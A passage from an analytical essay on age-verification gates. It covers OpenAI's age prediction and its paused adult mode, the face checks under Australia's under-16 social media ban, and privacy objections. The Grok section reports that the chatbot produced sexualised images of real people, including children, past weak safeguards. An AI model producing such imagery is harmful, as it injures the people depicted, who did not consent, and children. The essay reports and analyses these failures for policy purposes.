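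The number of accounts matters more than the number of prompts. If there were five accounts and the model missed all five, that would show at 95% confidence that the miss rate for accounts like these is at least 55%. But the accounts were scripted, with a false adult age and a short history, and OpenAI's model may need more than a week of history, so the result can't be compared directly with the 12%.

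The test does suggest an easy way to monitor the gate. OpenAI could count accounts that the gate classifies as adult but where ChatGPT's replies treat the user as a child. Some would belong to parents asking on a child's behalf or to adults writing fiction, so OpenAI would need to check a sample. The company has promised to include new under-18 evaluations in its system cards, but Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside the company knows how well the gate detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

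OpenAI originally planned to release its erotic "adult mode" in December 2025. It put the mode on hold in March 2026, telling the Financial Times that it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web describes the age-classification errors as one problem among several, including investors who saw little profit in the mode and training data that led models to produce illegal scenarios. The errors probably contributed to the decision, but the reports don't show that a better classifier would have prevented the hold.

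### Face checks under Australia's minimum age

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025, and many platforms use facial age estimation as one of their checks. Platforms told the regulator, eSafety, that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December (*Social Media Minimum Age*, 2026). The regulator rightly warns against inferring compliance from that number, because it counts the gate's decisions whether or not they were correct. It also includes unused and duplicate accounts, and doesn't show how many children the platforms missed.

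Surveys fill some of that gap. In early 2026, eSafety asked 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds about their children's accounts. The share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. But about seven in ten children who already had an account on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had it. A later survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 found a smaller fall, from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The surveys covered different ages, and the first asked parents, who may not know about every account, while the second asked children.

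Most of these failures had nothing to do with a threshold. Two-thirds of the parents whose child kept an account said that the platform hadn't yet asked for proof of age. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports, again from eSafety's data, that half of the children met no check. If a platform checks only half of its under-16s and its classifier misses 10% of those, the overall miss rate is

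50% + (50% × 10%) = 55%

Halving the classifier's miss rate would only reduce this to 52.5%. A provider should therefore measure how many minors reach the gate, as well as how many pass it.

The regulator also found that some platforms had encouraged children who had already declared an age under 16 to try an age check. Biometric Update quotes eSafety's objection that facial estimation makes more errors near 16, so many 14- and 15-year-olds would probably get "a false 16+ outcome". The problem is worse when most of the users being checked really are under 16. Suppose 950 of 1,000 are, and the check passes 15% of them and 90% of the rest. It will pass about 143 users who are under 16 and 45 who are old enough, so about three in four passes will be wrong. A facial estimate shouldn't overrule a user's declaration of being under 16, because that declaration is usually true.

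Some platforms let children retry the same check until they passed. One app allowed 24 attempts a day, according to Rintoul in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*. If a 15-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would have a 92% chance of passing at least once in 24 attempts. Counting attempts per account would reveal this problem immediately.

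In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but said it needed more evidence to establish a breach. It had issued no penalties by May, according to Rintoul. AFP reported in August that teenagers' use was almost back to its earlier level, and blamed software that hides a user's location. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because use doesn't always require an account. None of the published figures isolates the error rate of the face checks.

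### Grok in early 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, can generate images and is built into the social network X. At the start of 2026, users were creating sexualised pictures of real people with it, including children. In a risk assessment published on 27 January, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18, had weak safeguards and often produced sexual material. The organisation also noted that authorities were investigating xAI over explicit generated images of women and children.

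Those findings come from an advocacy group. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation of X earlier in January, but that does not mean X broke the law. X said that month that it had added measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

These accounts don't give a miss rate for either of Grok's gates, so they don't show whether a threshold was too low, a classifier was poor, or some requests never reached a check. A perfect age estimate would not have helped the adult women in the pictures, because the wrong was that they had not consented.

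Grok's output could spread on X immediately, so outsiders noticed the failure quickly. A service that returns images privately gets no such warning and has to rely on sampling its own output. If a provider had been monitoring the mix of requests, a surge in edits of real people's photos would have been a reason to recalibrate, or to switch the feature off while it investigated.

### Objections about privacy and exclusion

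Privacy groups object that platforms have to monitor all their users to identify the few who are minors. Meta's settlement with US states requires the company to work out the age of every user in those states and to apply its restrictions for teenagers to any account it hasn't verified within 14 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told AFP that the deal "enshrines Meta's harmful surveillance into law" and exposes users to data breaches and government requests.

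Providers mostly reply that the tradeoff is worth it. OpenAI called its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff" (404 Media, *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*). The Meta settlement sets more concrete limits, under which Meta may collect only the data that age estimation needs, adults can appeal, and outside auditors will regularly check how well the system works (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*). Meta says it deletes identity documents within 30 days.

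France has gone further with pornography sites. A separate company checks the user's age without knowing which site the user wants to visit, and the site learns only whether to let the user in. This answers much of the objection to identity checks. It doesn't help where a provider estimates age from conversations, because the provider has to process them to make the estimate.

The other objection is that the gate wrongly excludes some adults. Appeals help only those willing to hand over a selfie or document, so limiting what the gate restricts can do more to reduce the harm. The games platform Roblox asks for a face scan only from users who want to chat, so someone the software misjudges can still play.

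Children can also lose something when a gate keeps them out. Lueks and colleagues note the criticism that keeping children off social media may infringe their rights to information and free expression. In early evidence from eSafety, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3% in the law's first three months. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the under-16s who had accounts before the law still had one or had made a new one, so we can't tell from this how children would feel behind a gate that worked.
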